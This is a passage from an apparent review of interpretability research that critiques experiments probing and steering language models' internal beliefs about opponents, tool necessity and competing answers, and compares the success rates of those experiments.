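This reply supports the claim that the models played worse than their information allowed, but it doesn't establish whether a belief about the opponent caused their actions. The decoded belief may be a copy that the model doesn't use, or the model may not have formed the belief at all. A linear predictor given only the payoffs and past moves estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, since the task is mostly counting how often the opponent played A. The probe could have done that counting itself.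 The same gap appeared for the beliefs that models stated when asked, which is better evidence because the model produced those estimates itself, although in a separate run.

Part of the poor play came from a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. The bias stayed with the letter when the researchers swapped the labels. So a belief can help cause an action without determining it, if something irrelevant to the game favors a different action.

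A belief can completely control an action and still have no correlation with it. Suppose a perfect player meets an opponent who mostly plays A. For half of the possible payoffs, the best response is A, and for the other half it is B. Across all games, the player's belief and action then have a correlation of 0, although the belief determines every choice. Sobotka and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 in Llama and Qwen, but for this reason they don't treat them as evidence that the models' beliefs didn't affect their actions.

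Conversely, a model can act well without a belief that probes can read. In one variant, Llama had to work out from the payoffs which of two types of opponent it faced. Probes read the opponent's type worst in this variant, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that Llama may go directly from the history and payoffs to an action, without representing the opponent's type.

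The gap is smaller in at least one later model, GPT-5.4 mini. Playing the best response to its stated belief would have earned it more in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials with three.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, describe a similar gap in tool use. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, between 26.5% and 54.0% of the models' choices about whether to use a calculator didn't match this definition. Probes could often read both whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call one, and most mismatches arose in the step from representing necessity to choosing an action.

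In late layers, these two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. One could still influence the other, because a layer can read information along one direction and write its result along another. The necessity probe may detect only that a question is hard, in which case the model may never have represented that a tool would help.

### Amplifying the belief the model did not act on

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports a more positive result. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. In one task, the prompt makes a false claim, such as that George Auriol worked in London, and then asks where he worked. The correct answer is Paris. In the other task, the model must decide which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. The model can reason before answering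 in both tasks.

To measure a belief, the researchers took an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it into a separate run, where they had the model describe what it represented. If the description contained "London", they counted the activation as encoding the belief that the answer was London. A belief's dominance is the share of activations that encode it, and the more dominant belief usually matched the final answer. Asserting the false answer in the prompt raised its dominance much more than mentioning it in a neutral sentence, so dominance depends on more than whether the word appears.

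To intervene, the researchers searched the first half of a chain of thought for a token where an activation encoded the belief the model had not acted on and no layer encoded the other belief. They restarted the model from that token and added twice this activation at every tenth token, rescaling the result to its original length. They stopped adding it before the end of the phrase that introduces the final answer. The intervention counted as successful if the difference between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction, even if the answer stayed the same.

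| Task | Belief amplified | Success in Gemma | Success in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | False claim | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Facts | Correct answer | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Pronouns | Implausible reading | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Pronouns | Plausible reading | 73.5% | 71.4% |

The researchers compare these rates with a chance level of 50%, which may be too low because they always amplified the belief that the model had not acted on. Suppose the model scores "Paris" 4 points above "London", and an edit disrupts its reasoning and makes it less certain. If the difference falls to 3, the edit counts as a success, although it added no belief about London.

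The researchers don't report a control using a random vector or an activation from an unrelated question, either of which would show how much of the effect comes from disruption. Their edit was also large. If the original and injected activations have the same length and are at right angles, the edited activation has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the injected one and 0.45 with the original.

It is also unclear whether the injected activation carried a belief. The researchers chose it because they could read the word "London" from it. Injecting it may have changed what the model represented about Auriol, or it may have made "London" more likely wherever a city would fit. These effects are hard to distinguish because "London" is both the content of the belief and the answer, whereas an agent's position in a maze is different from its next move.

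A researcher could check this by injecting an activation from a neutral sentence such as "London is a city". If that shifted the answer just as much, the claim about Auriol would be irrelevant. They could also ask the model to reply "left" if Auriol worked in Paris and "right" if he worked in London, much as Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal wording. The model would have to reply without reasoning first, or it might write "London" and then infer "right" from its own text.

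### Why the results differ

The success rates look contradictory, but the three experiments measured different things.

| | Okcu and colleagues | Sobotka and colleagues | Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maze | A-or-B game | Two competing answers |
| What the researchers tried to add | The intended move | A belief about the opponent | A belief that matches one answer |
| Reasoning written after the edit began | None | None | The rest of the chain of thought |
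| What counts as success | The model switches to the intended move | Action probabilities move closer to the target | Answer scores shift in the intended direction |
| Steering success | 3.6% | About 70% | 67–85% |
| Comparison | 3.6% with a random direction | 50% assumed | 50% assumed |

Shifting a probability is much easier than changing an action. An edit that lowers the probability of the model's preferred action from 95% to 90% can count as a success in the A-or-B game but as a failure in the maze. So the high success rates could come from edits that would rarely change what a model does.

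The tasks also differ in how much the model has to compute between the belief and the action. If it believes that Auriol worked in London, it already has an answer. But it has to compare expected payoffs before it can act on a belief about the opponent, and find a route before it can act on a belief about a position in the maze. At each extra step, something else, such as the prompt or a bias towards a letter, could override an edited belief.

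The written text may explain much of the remaining difference. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues let the model keep reasoning during the edit, so the injected activation could influence the next few sentences, which could then influence the answer. The maze results fit this explanation, since new text redirected the model far more often than edited activations did. In the strategic games, writing the decoded belief into the prompt also changed the models' action probabilities considerably, although it didn't consistently earn more points. Running the unedited model on the reasoning written during an injection would show how much of the shift came through the text.

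An edit's effect is also easier to judge when compared with the effect of a real change in the surroundings. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) proposes changing the fact that should decide an action and checking that the action changes to match, then changing irrelevant details and checking that the action stays the same. If moving a wall in the prompt changed the agent's move in only 40% of cases, changing the move in 35% of cases by editing the agent's belief about the wall would be a strong result.
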